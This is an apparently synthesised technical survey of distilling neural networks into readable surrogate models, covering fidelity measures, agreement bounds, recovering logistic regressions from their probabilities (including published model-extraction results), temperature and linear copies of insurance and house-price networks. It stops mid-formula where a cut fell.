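# Distilling a deep network into an interpretable model: how much fidelity is lost, and why raw signals are hard

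## How a network is distilled into a simple model, and how the match is measured

A deep neural network is a function built from many layers of simple arithmetic. Training on examples sets its adjustable numbers, of which there are thousands to billions. A person can inspect all of them and still be unable to say why one patient gets a high risk score and another a low one. One response is to copy the network's behaviour into a model small enough to read. An analyst runs a large set of inputs through the network, records the outputs, and fits a simple model to those outputs instead of the true outcomes. If the simple model's outputs are nearly the same as the network's, reading it should reveal something about the network.

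Distillation is the copying of a network, called the teacher, into another model, called the student. A surrogate is a student that is simple enough to read and is used to explain the teacher. Using a surrogate is easiest to justify when the inputs are named features, which are quantities that mean something on their own, such as age or blood pressure. It is harder to justify for raw signals, such as the pixels of a photograph or the voltage samples of a heart trace, where no single input means much.

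### Origins

Copying a network into a decision tree predates the term "distillation". In the mid-1990s, Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-structured Representations of Trained Networks* treated a trained network as an oracle that a learning algorithm could query as often as it needed. Their algorithm, TREPAN, always expands the node where a split could improve the tree most, scored as the fraction of inputs that reach the node times the fraction of those on which the tree and network disagree. An ordinary tree learner runs short of data near the bottom of the tree because every split divides the examples among the branches. TREPAN generates new inputs that satisfy the conditions on the path so far and labels them with the network, so that it considers at least 1,000 examples before each split.

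Bucila, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil (2006) instead compressed ensembles, which pool the predictions of many models, into single models small and fast enough for devices such as hearing aids. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, generalised the technique and gave it its present name. On a standard test of 10,000 handwritten digits, their large network made 67 errors and a smaller one, trained in the normal way, made 146. The same small network made 74 errors when it was also trained to match the large network's outputs.

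Only Craven and Shavlik wanted a student that people could read. Later researchers wanted accurate students that needed less computation, which is why many distillation studies report the student's accuracy but not how closely it matches the teacher.

### The procedure

The analyst first chooses the inputs. These don't need true labels, so they can be the teacher's own training data, fresh unlabelled data or synthetic data, and the choice affects the result. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) split the training images of CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) into two halves, trained teachers on one half and distilled students on each. Students distilled on the half the teacher had not seen matched it more closely on test images, but were less accurate than students distilled on the teacher's half.

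Synthetic inputs are unlimited, but many may be impossible. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, added random noise to five numerical features of census records, a common way to generate inputs for a surrogate. About 73% of the new records broke a physical constraint, mostly because they contained negative capital gains or losses. A surrogate fitted to such records uses its few parameters to match the network on inputs that cannot occur.

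Next, the analyst records the teacher's outputs. A hard label is only the chosen class, while a soft label is the full set of class probabilities. A logit is the real-valued score that is converted into a probability. Teacher probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99 both become the hard label 1. Soft labels preserve the difference, and if the teacher is simple enough, its weights can be recovered exactly from them.

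The last two steps are to fit the student and then compare the two models on fresh inputs, because a flexible student can match the teacher on everything it was fitted to and diverge elsewhere.

### Fitting the student

For two classes, a logistic regression computes its logit as a weighted sum of the inputs and squashes the result into a probability:

s = w₀ + w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d,  q = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

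Each weight has a direct reading: raising x₁ by one unit multiplies the odds of the positive class by e^(w₁). If p is the teacher's probability for the same input, the loss on soft labels is the cross-entropy, averaged over n inputs:

loss = −(1/n) Σ ( p log q + (1 − p) log(1 − q) )

With hard labels, p is 0 or 1, and this loss is the ordinary loss of logistic regression. For a single input, its slope with respect to the student's logit is q − p, so the fit responds to gaps in probability. Teacher logits of 5 and 10 correspond to probabilities of 0.993 and 0.99995, which the loss hardly distinguishes.

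The alternative is least squares on the logits, with z for the teacher's logit:

loss = (1/2n) Σ (s − z)²

Ba and Caruana, in *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?*, preferred least squares on logits. In their three-class illustration, the teacher's logits are 10, 20 and 30, which give probabilities of roughly 2 × 10⁻⁹, 4 × 10⁻⁵ and 0.9999. Cross-entropy concentrates on the third class and nearly ignores the others, whereas least squares gives all three the same weight. Hinton and colleagues connected the two losses through a temperature, a number that divides the logits before they become probabilities. At high temperature, cross-entropy on soft labels turns into least squares on logits, provided that each input's logits average zero. They also cautioned that the teacher's very negative logits may be noise, because its training barely constrains them. When their student was much too small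 for the task, as surrogates nearly always are, intermediate temperatures worked best.

Both losses are convex in the weights of a linear student, so any local minimum is also the global minimum. If the fitted student matches badly on the inputs used to fit it, no other linear model of those inputs would have scored better on that loss. A deep student, by contrast, can match badly because the fitting missed a better solution. Stanton and colleagues distilled an image network into a student of identical design, so a perfect copy was possible. The student agreed with its teacher on 79% of its own training images after 300 passes through the data, and on 83% after 5,000. It reached nearly 100% when it started close enough to the teacher's weights.

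Two other kinds of student are common in this literature. One is the decision tree, which routes each case through yes-or-no tests on single inputs, such as whether age exceeds 60, and gives the same output to every case that reaches the same leaf. The usual algorithm grows the tree greedily, choosing at each node the test that leaves the teacher's outputs least varied within the two branches, so the finished tree may not be the best of its size. *Improving the Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks with Knowledge Distillation* (Liu, Wang and Matwin, 2018) applies this method to a network's logits.

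*Context-Adaptive Inference* (Yao, Jia and colleagues, 2026) places additive models among the classical statistical methods. An additive model replaces each weighted input with a curve, so its output is α + f₁(x₁) + … + f_d(x_d). A reader can plot one curve per input, but this basic form has no term for two inputs acting together.

### Measuring fidelity

Fidelity is the closeness of the student's outputs to the teacher's on a stated set of inputs. Three measures are common:

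- The agreement rate is the fraction of inputs to which both models assign the same class.
- R-squared is the share of the variance in the teacher's output that the student reproduces, 1 − Σ(z − s)² / Σ(z − z̄)², where z̄ is the teacher's average output. The linearity score is the R-squared of the best linear student.
- The root-mean-square error, or RMSE, is the typical size of the gap between the two outputs. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) uses it on predicted probabilities, over 50,000 synthetic inputs near the case that the surrogate should explain.

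For example, suppose two inputs, a and b, are each +1 or −1 with equal chance, and the teacher's logit is 2a + b + 2ab. The last term is an interaction, meaning that the effect of a depends on b. Over the four equally likely inputs, ab is uncorrelated with both a and b, so no weighted sum of a and b can approximate any part of it. The best linear student under least squares is therefore 2a + b, which omits the interaction.

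| a | b | Teacher's logit | Student's logit | Same class? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 5 | 3 | yes |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | no |
| −1 | +1 | −3 | −1 | yes |
| −1 | −1 | −1 | −3 | yes |

The teacher's variance is 2² + 1² + 2² = 9, and the student reproduces 2² + 1² = 5 of it, so R-squared is 5/9, or about 0.56. The RMSE is 2, and the two models agree on three of the four inputs.

The student is easy to read, but it gives the wrong effect for a in every individual case. In the student, moving a from −1 to +1 always raises the logit by 4, while in the teacher it raises the logit by 8 when b is +1 and leaves it unchanged when b is −1. An additive model would do no better here, but a tree that splits on a and then b would match the teacher exactly.

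The choice of loss also matters. When the linear student is fitted with cross-entropy on soft labels, it is about −0.62 + 1.23a + 0.74b. This student agrees with the teacher on all four inputs, but its R-squared on the logits is only 0.44, so it does better than the other student on agreement and worse on R-squared.

All of these figures also depend on the inputs, even when the teacher and student stay the same. The original student, 2a + b, agreed with the teacher on 75% of the original inputs. If b is +1 in every record the analyst holds, the teacher reduces to 4a + 1, and the original student agrees with it 100% of the time. Because this function is linear, a refitted student would match it exactly. If b is −1 in every record, the teacher's logit is always −1. The original student then agrees with it 50% of the time, and R-squared is undefined because the teacher's output has no variance.

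Burger found the same effect with a small but real network that separated two interlocking crescents of points. Burger fitted a logistic regression to the network's outputs around each of 50 points near the decision boundary. The mean squared difference between the two models' probabilities was 0.054 over the whole neighbourhood and 0.109 close to the point being explained. Only 4.3% of the sampled inputs fell that close, so they had little effect on the average.

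### Fidelity, accuracy and readability

Fidelity is how closely the student's outputs match the teacher's, and accuracy is how closely a model's outputs match the true outcomes. A student is readable if a person can say what each of its inputs and each of its weights or rules means. A student can do well on any two of these and fail on the third.

A faithful student, however readable, is inaccurate whenever its teacher is. Burger points out that a good surrogate may reproduce the errors and spurious relationships of the model it copies, which is what someone auditing that model will want.

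An accurate student can also be unfaithful, so its accuracy is poor evidence that it explains anything about the teacher. Stanton and colleagues distilled a CIFAR-100 network into a student with the same architecture. When fitted to few images, the student was more accurate than the teacher, so the two must have differed. As the researchers added synthetic images, the student agreed more with the teacher but became less accurate. When the teacher was an ensemble of three networks, agreement and accuracy rose together, so they do not always conflict. In language models, *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports only a weak and statistically insignificant correlation between a student's agreement with its teacher and its performance.

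A distilled model can also easily be faithful and accurate but impossible to read. Stanton and colleagues distilled a small digit-recognition network into a second network of the same design. The two agreed on over 99% of test digits, but the second network is as opaque as the first.

Readability is the hardest of the three properties to measure. Craven and Shavlik acknowledged this and counted nodes and symbols instead. In finding protein-coding regions in DNA, TREPAN's trees averaged 10 internal nodes, compared with 155 for trees that a standard algorithm learned from the true labels. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, likewise describe simplicity as a widely used proxy for transparency. Size is a fair proxy as long as the inputs are named features. A logistic regression on a 28-by-28-pixel digit image is also simple,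 with 784 weights and an intercept, but it is hard to interpret because nobody can say what an individual pixel means.

### What two accuracies reveal about agreement

Where a study gives only the accuracies of teacher and student, the agreement rate is unknown but not unconstrained. Let the accuracies be A and B on the same test set. The teacher errs on a fraction 1 − A of the inputs and the student on 1 − B, so at least one of them errs on no more than 2 − A − B. On all the other inputs, at least A + B − 1 of the total, both give the true class and therefore agree. In the other direction, the more accurate model must be right on at least |A − B| of the inputs where the other is wrong, and there they disagree. Hence:

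A + B − 1 ≤ agreement ≤ 1 − |A − B|

Stanton and colleagues illustrate both limits with three unrelated models that are 55%, 75% and 95% accurate. The 55% and 95% models can agree on at most 60% of inputs. The 75% and 95% models must agree on at least 70%, even though neither learned from the other.

The upper limit matters most for simple students, which are often much less accurate than their teachers. A student whose accuracy is 20 points lower can agree with its teacher on at most 80% of inputs, however well it was fitted. The lower limit leaves out inputs that both models get wrong. With two classes, the models agree on those inputs too, but with more classes their wrong answers may differ. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, count any two wrong answers as a match, so their overlap figures for people and image networks are not agreement rates in the sense used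 here.

If two models with accuracies A and B err independently on a two-class task, they should agree by chance at a rate of AB + (1 − A)(1 − B). Craven and Shavlik reported accuracies and measured fidelity for four such tasks, so the measured fidelity can be compared with both the limits and the chance level.

| Task | Network accuracy | Tree accuracy | Limits on agreement | Expected by chance | Measured agreement |
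|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 81.8% | 66.3–97.3% | 71.9% | 94.1% |
| DNA promoters | 90.6% | 87.6% | 78.2–97.0% | 80.5% | 85.7% |
| Protein coding | 94.1% | 91.4% | 85.5–97.3% | 86.5% | 92.4% |
| Congressional votes | 92.2% | 90.8% | 83.0–98.6% | 84.4% | 95.9% |

The limits are wide, and accuracy alone would not have distinguished these cases. The heart-disease tree has the lowest accuracy of the four, but its agreement with its network is far above chance. The promoter tree's agreement with its network (85.7%) is only about five points above chance and is lower than its agreement with the true labels (87.6%).

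Geirhos and colleagues correct for chance by dividing the agreement above chance by the largest possible agreement above chance. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) cautions that this corrected score can never be high when the two accuracies are far apart. Agreement above chance is also weak evidence of copying, since two models trained separately on the same task tend to get the same hard cases wrong. Stanton and colleagues therefore add a control by distilling a second student from an independently trained teacher and measuring how well it matches the first teacher. On CIFAR-100, these second students often agreed with the first teacher nearly as well as its own student did.

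## Recovering a logistic regression from its own answers

A student model can match its teacher poorly because the labels contain too little information or because the student cannot represent what the teacher computes. If both are logistic regressions on the same inputs, the student can represent the teacher exactly, so any mismatch comes from the labels or from how the analyst uses them.

### One equation per probability

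A logistic regression with d inputs has d + 1 unknown numbers, namely d weights and an intercept. Anyone who sees its probability p for an input x can turn that probability back into a logit:

ln( p / (1 − p) ) = w₀ + w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d

The analyst knows the left-hand side and every x, so this is one linear equation in the d + 1 unknowns. A set of d + 1 such equations has exactly one solution if none of them follows from the others.

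Suppose a teacher with two inputs returns 0.269 at (0, 0), 0.731 at (1, 0) and 0.378 at (0, 1). The logits are about −1, 1 and −0.5, so the intercept is −1 and the weights are 2 and 0.5. Answers at (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2) would not be enough to find both weights, because the third logit follows from the first two. The analyst would learn only that the weights add up to 2.5.

Ordinary training finds the same weights as solving for them algebraically. In *Towards Understanding Knowledge Distillation*, Phuong and Lampert (2019) analysed a linear teacher without an intercept and a linear student that starts from zero weights and minimises cross-entropy on soft labels. They proved that the student converges to the teacher's exact weights if it has at least d examples and the inputs come from a continuous distribution. With fewer examples, it converges to the projection of the teacher's weights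 onto the span of the training inputs. This is because each training step adds a weighted sum of those inputs to the student's weights, which therefore stay at zero in any direction orthogonal to all the inputs.

This matters to anyone who reads the weights. If the teacher's weights are 2 and 0.5 and the student is trained only on the input (1, 1), the student learns weights of 1.25 and 1.25. It reproduces the teacher's label exactly, but both weights are wrong. The same thing happens with any number of records if the two features are always equal.

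### What a hard label leaves out

A hard label gives only the sign of the logit. As *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?* (2022) explains for linear classifiers, each label gives an inequality instead of an equation, and many different sets of weights satisfy the same inequalities. Multiplying the intercept and all the weights by ten changes no hard label, so the analyst can learn the position of the boundary but not the size of the weights, however many labels the analyst collects. Without that size, the analyst cannot interpret a weight as a multiplier of the odds, e^(w₁).

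Even locating the boundary takes many labels if the inputs are random. *On the sample complexity of parameter estimation in logistic regression* (Hsu and Mazumdar, 2023) studies normally distributed inputs and weights scaled to length 1. When each label gives only the side of the boundary, the number of labels required grows in proportion to d/ε, where d is the number of features and ε is the allowed distance between the estimated and true weights. For 41 features and ε = 0.01, the paper's lower bound works out to 184 labels to succeed even half the time. If the model returned probabilities instead and had no intercept, 41 of them would give the weights exactly.

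Hard labels from a teacher are still better than true outcomes, which are partly random. Hsu and Mazumdar also studied labels drawn at random using the logistic regression's own probabilities. If the underlying weights have length 1 or less, so that outcomes are noisy, the number of examples needed grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε. At ε = 0.01, that means about 100 times as many examples, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

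An analyst who can choose the inputs does much better. The line segment between an input that the teacher labels positive and one that it labels negative must cross the decision boundary. Testing the midpoint halves the interval that contains the crossing, so 20 labels locate it to within a millionth of the original distance.

Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, measured how large these differences are in practice. They were concerned about theft, because companies were selling access to models by the query and a customer might copy a model for less than the cost of using it. On six two-class data sets, they trained logistic regressions and recovered each one from d + 1 probabilities. This took 41 queries on average and 113 for the largest model, which had 112 inputs. The copies agreed with the originals on every input tested, and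 their probabilities differed by less than a billionth.

When the models returned only a class, Lowd and Meek's line-search method needed about 2,050 queries on average and up to 5,650. The average was 50 times the number needed when the models also returned probabilities. An adaptive method needed fewer queries but was less exact. It fits a student, queries the teacher near the student's current decision boundary, and refits. After 827 queries on average, the student agreed with the teacher on over 99% of inputs.

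The saving from probabilities was also large for models with more classes and for small neural networks:

| Teacher | What it returns | Average queries | Agreement on test inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, 2 classes | Probabilities | 41 | 100% |
| Logistic regression, 2 classes | Class only | 827 | over 99% |
| Logistic regression, 3–10 classes | Probabilities | 260 | 100% |
| Logistic regression, 3–10 classes | Class only | 26,000 | over 99.9% |
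| Network with 20 hidden neurons | Probabilities | 5,410 | over 99.9% |
| Network with 20 hidden neurons | Class only | 108,200 | 99.2% |

The networks were harder to recover because their equations are nonlinear and the fitting can settle on a wrong solution, as it did when Stanton and colleagues copied an image network.

Real services round their probabilities, so the equations used to recover the model are no longer exact. Tramèr and colleagues found that rounding to four or five decimal places had no effect on their attack on multi-class logistic regressions. Rounding to two or three places weakened the attack, but it still did far better than the one that used only class labels.

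The error that rounding introduces depends on where the input lies. A reported probability of 0.50 means the true value is between 0.495 and 0.505, so the logit is within 0.02 of zero. A reported 0.99 allows any logit from about 4.2 to 5.3, and a reported 1.00 gives no usable equation. An analyst with a limited number of queries should therefore use them on inputs to which the teacher assigns probabilities near 0.5.

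### Labels that the student never saw

Recovering a teacher's weights also recovers whatever those weights have memorised. Behrens and Zdeborová (2025), in *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, showed this using data with no pattern. Each example consists of d random numbers and a label chosen as if by coin flip, so a logistic regression can do well on the data only by memorising it. The researchers trained a teacher on n examples, gave a student the teacher's logits for a fraction r of them, and tested the student on the true labels of the rest.

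A student trained on hard labels should score 50% on those withheld examples, because the labels are independent coin flips. The teacher's logits, however, depend on its weights, which training adjusted to fit all n examples, including the withheld ones.

The outcome depends on two thresholds, both in examples per input dimension, n/d:

- **What the teacher can memorise.** A linear classifier can fit random labels perfectly up to about 2 examples per dimension. This is a 1965 result of Thomas Cover, and it becomes sharp as d grows. With d = 1,600, Behrens and Zdeborová measured a limit of about 1.96, or some 3,100 examples.
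- **What identifies the teacher.** The teacher in this experiment has d weights and no intercept, so the student needs d logits. It receives rn of them, and rn reaches d when n/d = 1/r.

For d = 1,600 and r = 0.8, the identification threshold is 1.25 examples per dimension, or 2,000 examples. In the experiment, the student passed 99% accuracy on the withheld labels at about 1.26 examples per dimension, or 2,016 examples. It was trained on the logits of about 1,613 of these, just over one per weight, and tested on the other 403 or so.

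Full recovery requires n/d to be between 1/r and 2, which is possible only if the student sees more than half of the examples. Below 1/r, the student can still beat chance, because even an incomplete set of equations narrows down the weights. Above 2, a student with enough logits still has perfect fidelity to the teacher, but its accuracy on the withheld labels falls because the teacher now gets some of its own training labels wrong.

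The leak also occurs in nonlinear models, though it is less complete. Behrens and Zdeborová trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to memorise 6,000 random number sequences, each randomly assigned one of 1,000 classes. They then trained students with the same design on soft labels for 20%, 50% or 80% of the sequences. The students correctly classified 21%, 52% and 65% of the withheld sequences, respectively, compared with about 0.1% for guessing. No setting the researchers tried gave full recovery.

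### Temperature

Temperature strongly affects how much a soft label reveals when the probabilities are rounded. It has no effect when they are exact, because an analyst who knows the temperature can multiply the recovered logits by it. The table shows the probabilities for logits of 5 and 10, rounded to two decimal places.

| Temperature | Logit of 5 | Logit of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
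| 1 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Soft labels turn into hard labels at very low temperatures, and at very high ones they all become equal, so even the class is lost. The two logits stay clearly apart only at temperatures in between.

Temperature also affects which solution a student learns when it is flexible enough to find more than one. Behrens and Zdeborová trained small transformers, the type of network used in language models, to add two whole numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. They stopped training some teachers after they had memorised their training sums but before they learned the general rule. At temperature 10, students that saw enough of the memorised sums perfectly reproduced the ones withheld from them, and did as badly as their teachers on sums outside the teachers' training data. At temperature 0.1, the students' results no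 longer depended on which teacher had labelled the data, and with enough examples they learned the general rule. The higher temperature gave better fidelity, which a surrogate needs, but worse accuracy.

Raising the temperature cannot correct every poor label. Qin, Deng and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *A Label is Worth a Thousand Images in Dataset Distillation*, trained students on very few images and found that teachers stopped early in training gave more useful labels than fully trained ones, whose probabilities were sharper. A higher temperature improved the students but did not change the best point to stop training the teacher, so the extra training had changed the content of the labels as well as their sharpness.

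### Many classes

A logistic regression for c classes computes a separate weighted sum s_k for each class and returns the probabilities p_k = e^(s_k) / Σ e^(s_j). Dividing one probability by another cancels the denominator:

ln( p_k / p_c ) = s_k − s_c

Each soft label therefore gives c − 1 linear equations, each comparing one of the other classes with the last class. More classes also mean more unknowns, but each class has its own equations, so d + 1 suitable queries determine the model whatever the number of classes. Only the differences between the s_k matter, because adding the same amount to every s_k leaves the probabilities unchanged. Tramèr and colleagues fitted the copy numerically with one query per parameter, which took 650 queries for a digit classifier with 64 inputs and 10 classes, whereas solving for the parameters from the ratios would take 65.

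Behrens and Zdeborová's experiments fit this count. As they raised the number of classes c from 2 to 50, the number of examples needed to identify the teacher stayed roughly proportional to d, while the number the teacher could memorise grew about as fast as c / log c.

One way to compare the two kinds of label is to count bits, where one bit settles one yes-or-no question. A hard label among 1,000 classes carries at most log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. Bao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Dataset Distillation as Data Compression*, put a soft label over the same classes at about 15,456 bits. They divided the space of possible probability vectors into cells of width ε and counted the cells, which for K classes gives

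bits ≈ −(K − 1) log₂ ε − log₂ (K − 1)!

The figure is for single-precision (32-bit) numbers, with ε = 2⁻²⁴. It is an upper bound because it is calculated as if every possible vector were equally likely, whereas a trained teacher assigns almost no probability to most classes on most inputs.

In a two-class task, the soft label is a single number p, since the other class has probability 1 − p. The same formula then gives 24 bits for the soft label, compared with 1 bit for the hard label. If the teacher's probabilities are rounded to two decimal places, the soft label carries less than 7 bits.

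These figures measure what a label could hold, which is different from what a student can learn from it. Once d + 1 exact probabilities have determined a logistic regression, the analyst can predict every later probability, so further labels add nothing. Zhao and Zhu (2023), in *Towards the Fundamental Limits of Knowledge Transfer over Finite Domains*, studied the opposite extreme, in which nothing learned about one input helps with another. With S possible inputs, A classes and n examples, they found that the student's error shrinks as √(SA/n) if it sees only a sampled class, and as S/n, regardless of the number of classes, if it sees the full soft label. For 1,000 inputs, 10 classes and a million examples, these rates come to 0.1 and 0.001, ignoring constants.

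Sucholutsky, Battleday and colleagues (2022), in *On the Informativeness of Supervision Signals*, instead counted comparisons of the form "this item is closer to class A than to class B". With 100 classes and one example of each, their formulas give 19,800 comparisons from hard labels and 990,000 from soft labels, out of 3.9 million possible. With many examples per class, both counts grow at the same rate, and the authors conclude that cheap hard labels are a reasonable choice for very large data sets.

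The measured gains from soft labels are much smaller than the ratio of bits. On TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, Qin and colleagues found that students trained on soft labels needed about one-sixth as many images to reach the same accuracy. On a 1,000-class set with 10 images per class, soft labels raised accuracy from 3.9% to 23.9%.

Much of the benefit came from the smaller probabilities. When Qin and colleagues kept only the 32 largest of the 200 probabilities, the student needed about four times as many images to match its teacher. When they removed every image of one class but kept that class's probabilities in the labels of other images, the student could still recognise the class. This may be because, in the ratio equations, a soft label for a picture of a dog also constrains the weights for "cat".

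Soft labels also help in two-class tasks, especially when the student is very small. Mandal, Lin and Srikant (2024), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Soft-Label vs Hard-Label Training in Neural Networks*, trained networks to tell whether a handwritten digit was greater than 4. With four hidden neurons, a student trained on the true classes reached 88.8% accuracy, and one trained on the teacher's probabilities reached 95.6%. With eight neurons, the difference was less than one percentage point. The 512-neuron teacher reached 98.3%, so soft labels closed most of the gap between the four-neuron student and the teacher.

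### When the teacher is another kind of model

A student can recover the teacher from d + 1 answers only if the teacher is linear in the student's inputs. Mandal and colleagues object more generally that the linear theory of distillation assumes the teacher and student share the same features, whereas a small student of a large network usually has different ones.

Tramèr and colleagues met a mild form of the problem when they copied logistic regressions hosted by Amazon. By default, the service sorted each numerical input into ranges and gave each range its own weight, so the logit jumped where one range ended and the next began. The researchers first had to search for these jumps to find the ranges. Once they had converted the inputs as the service did, they could use the linear equations again, and their copies matched the originals on every input tested.

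Decision trees need a different method. A tree gives the same probability to every input in a leaf, so the value doesn't show where the leaf ends. Tramèr and colleagues used the value to identify the leaf, then changed one input feature at a time to find where the value changed. When every leaf had a distinct output, this method recovered the trees exactly. For a tree with 193 leaves but only 28 distinct outputs, the basic version of the method produced a copy that matched the original on 92% of test inputs.

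In both cases, the researchers succeeded because they could give the copy the same form as the original. A surrogate for a deep network has to be simpler than its teacher, so the equations usually have no common solution. The mismatch cannot show up in the first d + 1 labels, because d + 1 independent equations can always be solved. For example, the earlier teacher has the logit 2a + b + 2ab, where a and b are each +1 or −1. A linear student has three unknowns, and the labels at (+1, +1), (+1, −1) and (−1, +1) fix its logit as −2 + 4a + 3b. At the remaining point, (−1, −1), the student gives a logit of −9, while the teacher gives −1.

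No linear student fits all four labels exactly, and least squares again gives 2a + b, with an R-squared of 5/9. More labels reduce the uncertainty about which linear student is best, but they cannot make that student match the teacher more closely.

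## Linear copies of networks that predict insurance costs and house prices

How closely a linear student can match a network depends on how nonlinear the network is. Eshbaugh (2025) measured this match for three small networks in *Faithful to What?*, then checked how well the linear students predicted the true outcomes. The networks predict quantities rather than classes, so there are no probabilities to convert. Each student is an ordinary least-squares regression fitted to its network's output.

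### The linearity score

For a network f and its best linear student g, the linearity score is

λ(f) = 1 − E[(f(x) − g(x))²] / Var(f(x))

where E is the average over the inputs. A score of 1 means that the network is linear on those inputs, and a score of 0 means that the best linear student does no better than a constant. The exact best student cannot score below 0, because a constant is itself a linear model, but a student fitted to one sample can score below 0 on another.

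The score describes the network, not the data, because a network can learn a function that is either more or less linear than the pattern in its data.

Eshbaugh first tried the score on a case with a known answer. The outcome was x·sin(x) plus a little noise, for x between −4 and 4, and the network had two hidden layers of 64 units. The network predicted the outcome with an R-squared of 0.98, while its linear student and a linear model fitted directly to the data both scored about −0.01. The linearity score was also −0.01, as expected, because x·sin(x) has the same value at x and −x, so the best straight line is flat.

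The second network had hidden layers of 32 and 16 units and predicted people's medical insurance costs. Its linearity score was 0.92, so a linear student reproduced nearly all of the variance in the network's output. Against the true costs, the network had an R-squared of 0.87, a linear model fitted directly to the data had 0.78, and the student had only 0.67.

### Why a faithful copy can predict worse than a plain linear model

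Eshbaugh attributes the student's poor result to the nonlinear part of the network's function, which the student leaves out. That omission explains why the student predicts worse than the network, but not why it predicts worse than the direct linear model, which has no nonlinear part either.

The explanation lies in the network's errors. Let y be the true outcome, b the best linear fit to y, and g the best linear fit to the network's output f. The difference b − g is then the best linear fit to the errors, y − f. The two linear models coincide only if those errors average zero and are uncorrelated with every input. Otherwise the student inherits the linear part of the network's errors, and its squared error is

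E[(y − g)²] = E[(y − b)²] + E[(b − g)²]

The cross term is zero because the residual from the best linear fit, y − b, is uncorrelated with every linear function of the inputs. The student's extra squared error therefore equals the mean squared distance between the two linear fits.

For example, suppose one input takes the values −1, 0 and 1 equally often, and the network slightly underestimates how much the outcome varies:

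| Input | True outcome | Network | Direct linear model | Linear student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −7 | −6 | −8 | −7 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 13 | 12 | 12 | 11 |
| Mean squared error | | 0.67 | 2.00 | 2.67 |

The student's linearity score is 0.96, and the network is more accurate than either linear model. But the student is the least accurate of the three because it copies the network's slope of 9, when the best slope is 10. The two lines are 1 apart at both ends and meet in the middle, so their mean squared distance is 0.67, which is exactly the student's extra error over the best line.

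The same arithmetic gives reason to doubt the size of the gap in the insurance result. As a share of the variance in true costs, the student's extra error is 0.78 − 0.67 = 0.11, and the network's total squared error is 1 − 0.87 = 0.13. If the identity held exactly here, a linear function of the inputs would account for about 85% of the network's squared error. Adding that function to the network's output would raise its R-squared from 0.87 to 0.98. Training normally removes errors that simple, so much of the gap may come from the particular sample or from the way the student was fitted.

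The identity holds for the whole population, and for any data set on which both linear models are exact least-squares fits. On separate test records, either model can do better by chance. The study is also small, with two real data sets and no network with more than 128 hidden units. The direction of the result follows from the algebra, but 0.67 is weak evidence of how large the loss usually is.

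An analyst who wants a linear model for prediction should therefore fit it to the true outcomes. The student is still the right model for explaining the network, and comparing its weights with those of the direct model shows which inputs the network over- or underweights on average. Auditors of risk scores make a similar comparison with additive models.

### House prices outside the training range

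Fidelity depends on the inputs, so in a third experiment Eshbaugh also measured it outside the range where the network was trained. The data were house values in California districts from the 1990 census, and the network had one hidden layer of 128 units. Eshbaugh trained on the middle 80% of districts by income, then ran the same tests on the poorest 10% and the richest 10%. Errors are in units of $100,000.

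| Income range | Linearity score | Network's RMSE | Student's RMSE | Student minus network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest 10% | 0.289 | 0.548 | 0.676 | +0.128 |
| Middle 80% | about 0.65 | 0.519 | 0.718 | +0.199 |
| Highest 10% | about 0.65 | 0.927 | 0.841 | −0.086 |

The linearity score is about the same for middle-income districts as for the richest ones, but the network predicts better in the middle and its linear student predicts better at the top. The student drops the nonlinear part of the network's function, which improved predictions in the range where the network was trained and made them worse in the richest districts.

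In the poorest districts, the score falls by more than half, yet the student's accuracy is closer to the network's than it is in middle-income districts. Eshbaugh takes the low score to mean that the network is highly nonlinear in the poorest districts. The score may also be low because predicted prices vary little among those districts. It divides by the variance of the network's output, so when that variance is small, a gap of the same size in dollars gives a lower score.

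### One linear model per region

A linear student gives each input the same weight everywhere. A model-based tree splits the inputs with yes-or-no tests, like an ordinary decision tree, but each leaf holds a linear model instead of a constant. Such a tree suits teachers in which one input changes the effect of another. For the earlier teacher, 2a + b + 2ab, one split on b is enough because the teacher is linear on each side.

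*Leveraging Model-based Trees as Interpretable Surrogate Models for Model Distillation* (Herbinger, Dandl and colleagues, 2023) compares four algorithms for growing these trees. SLIM tries every split and keeps the one that reduces the squared error most. The other three first use a statistical test to choose an input, then look for the best place to split it. MOB and CTree test whether the linear model's weights are stable across the values of an input, while GUIDE tests whether the signs of the linear model's errors depend on an input. The experiments used simulated data, and the teachers were regression models and XGBoost, an ensemble of decision trees. The results show what such students can represent, but not how well they match deep networks, because none of the teachers was one.

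In one simulation, the slope of an input x₂ was −8, 0, 8 or 16, depending on a yes-or-no input and on whether a third input was above its average. The formula implies that a single linear student would have an R-squared of about 0.18. With XGBoost as the teacher, SLIM and GUIDE reached 0.83 on test data with two regions and 0.99 with four. MOB and CTree averaged about 15 and 13 regions but reached only 0.98 and 0.96. They mostly split on x₂ instead of on the two inputs that determine its slope.

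Smooth interactions are harder to read from a tree. Another simulated outcome was x₁ + 4x₂ + 3x₂x₃, with each input spread evenly between −1 and 1. If a tree cuts the range of x₃ into k equal slices and fits a linear model in each, the formula gives

R² = 1 − 0.15/k²

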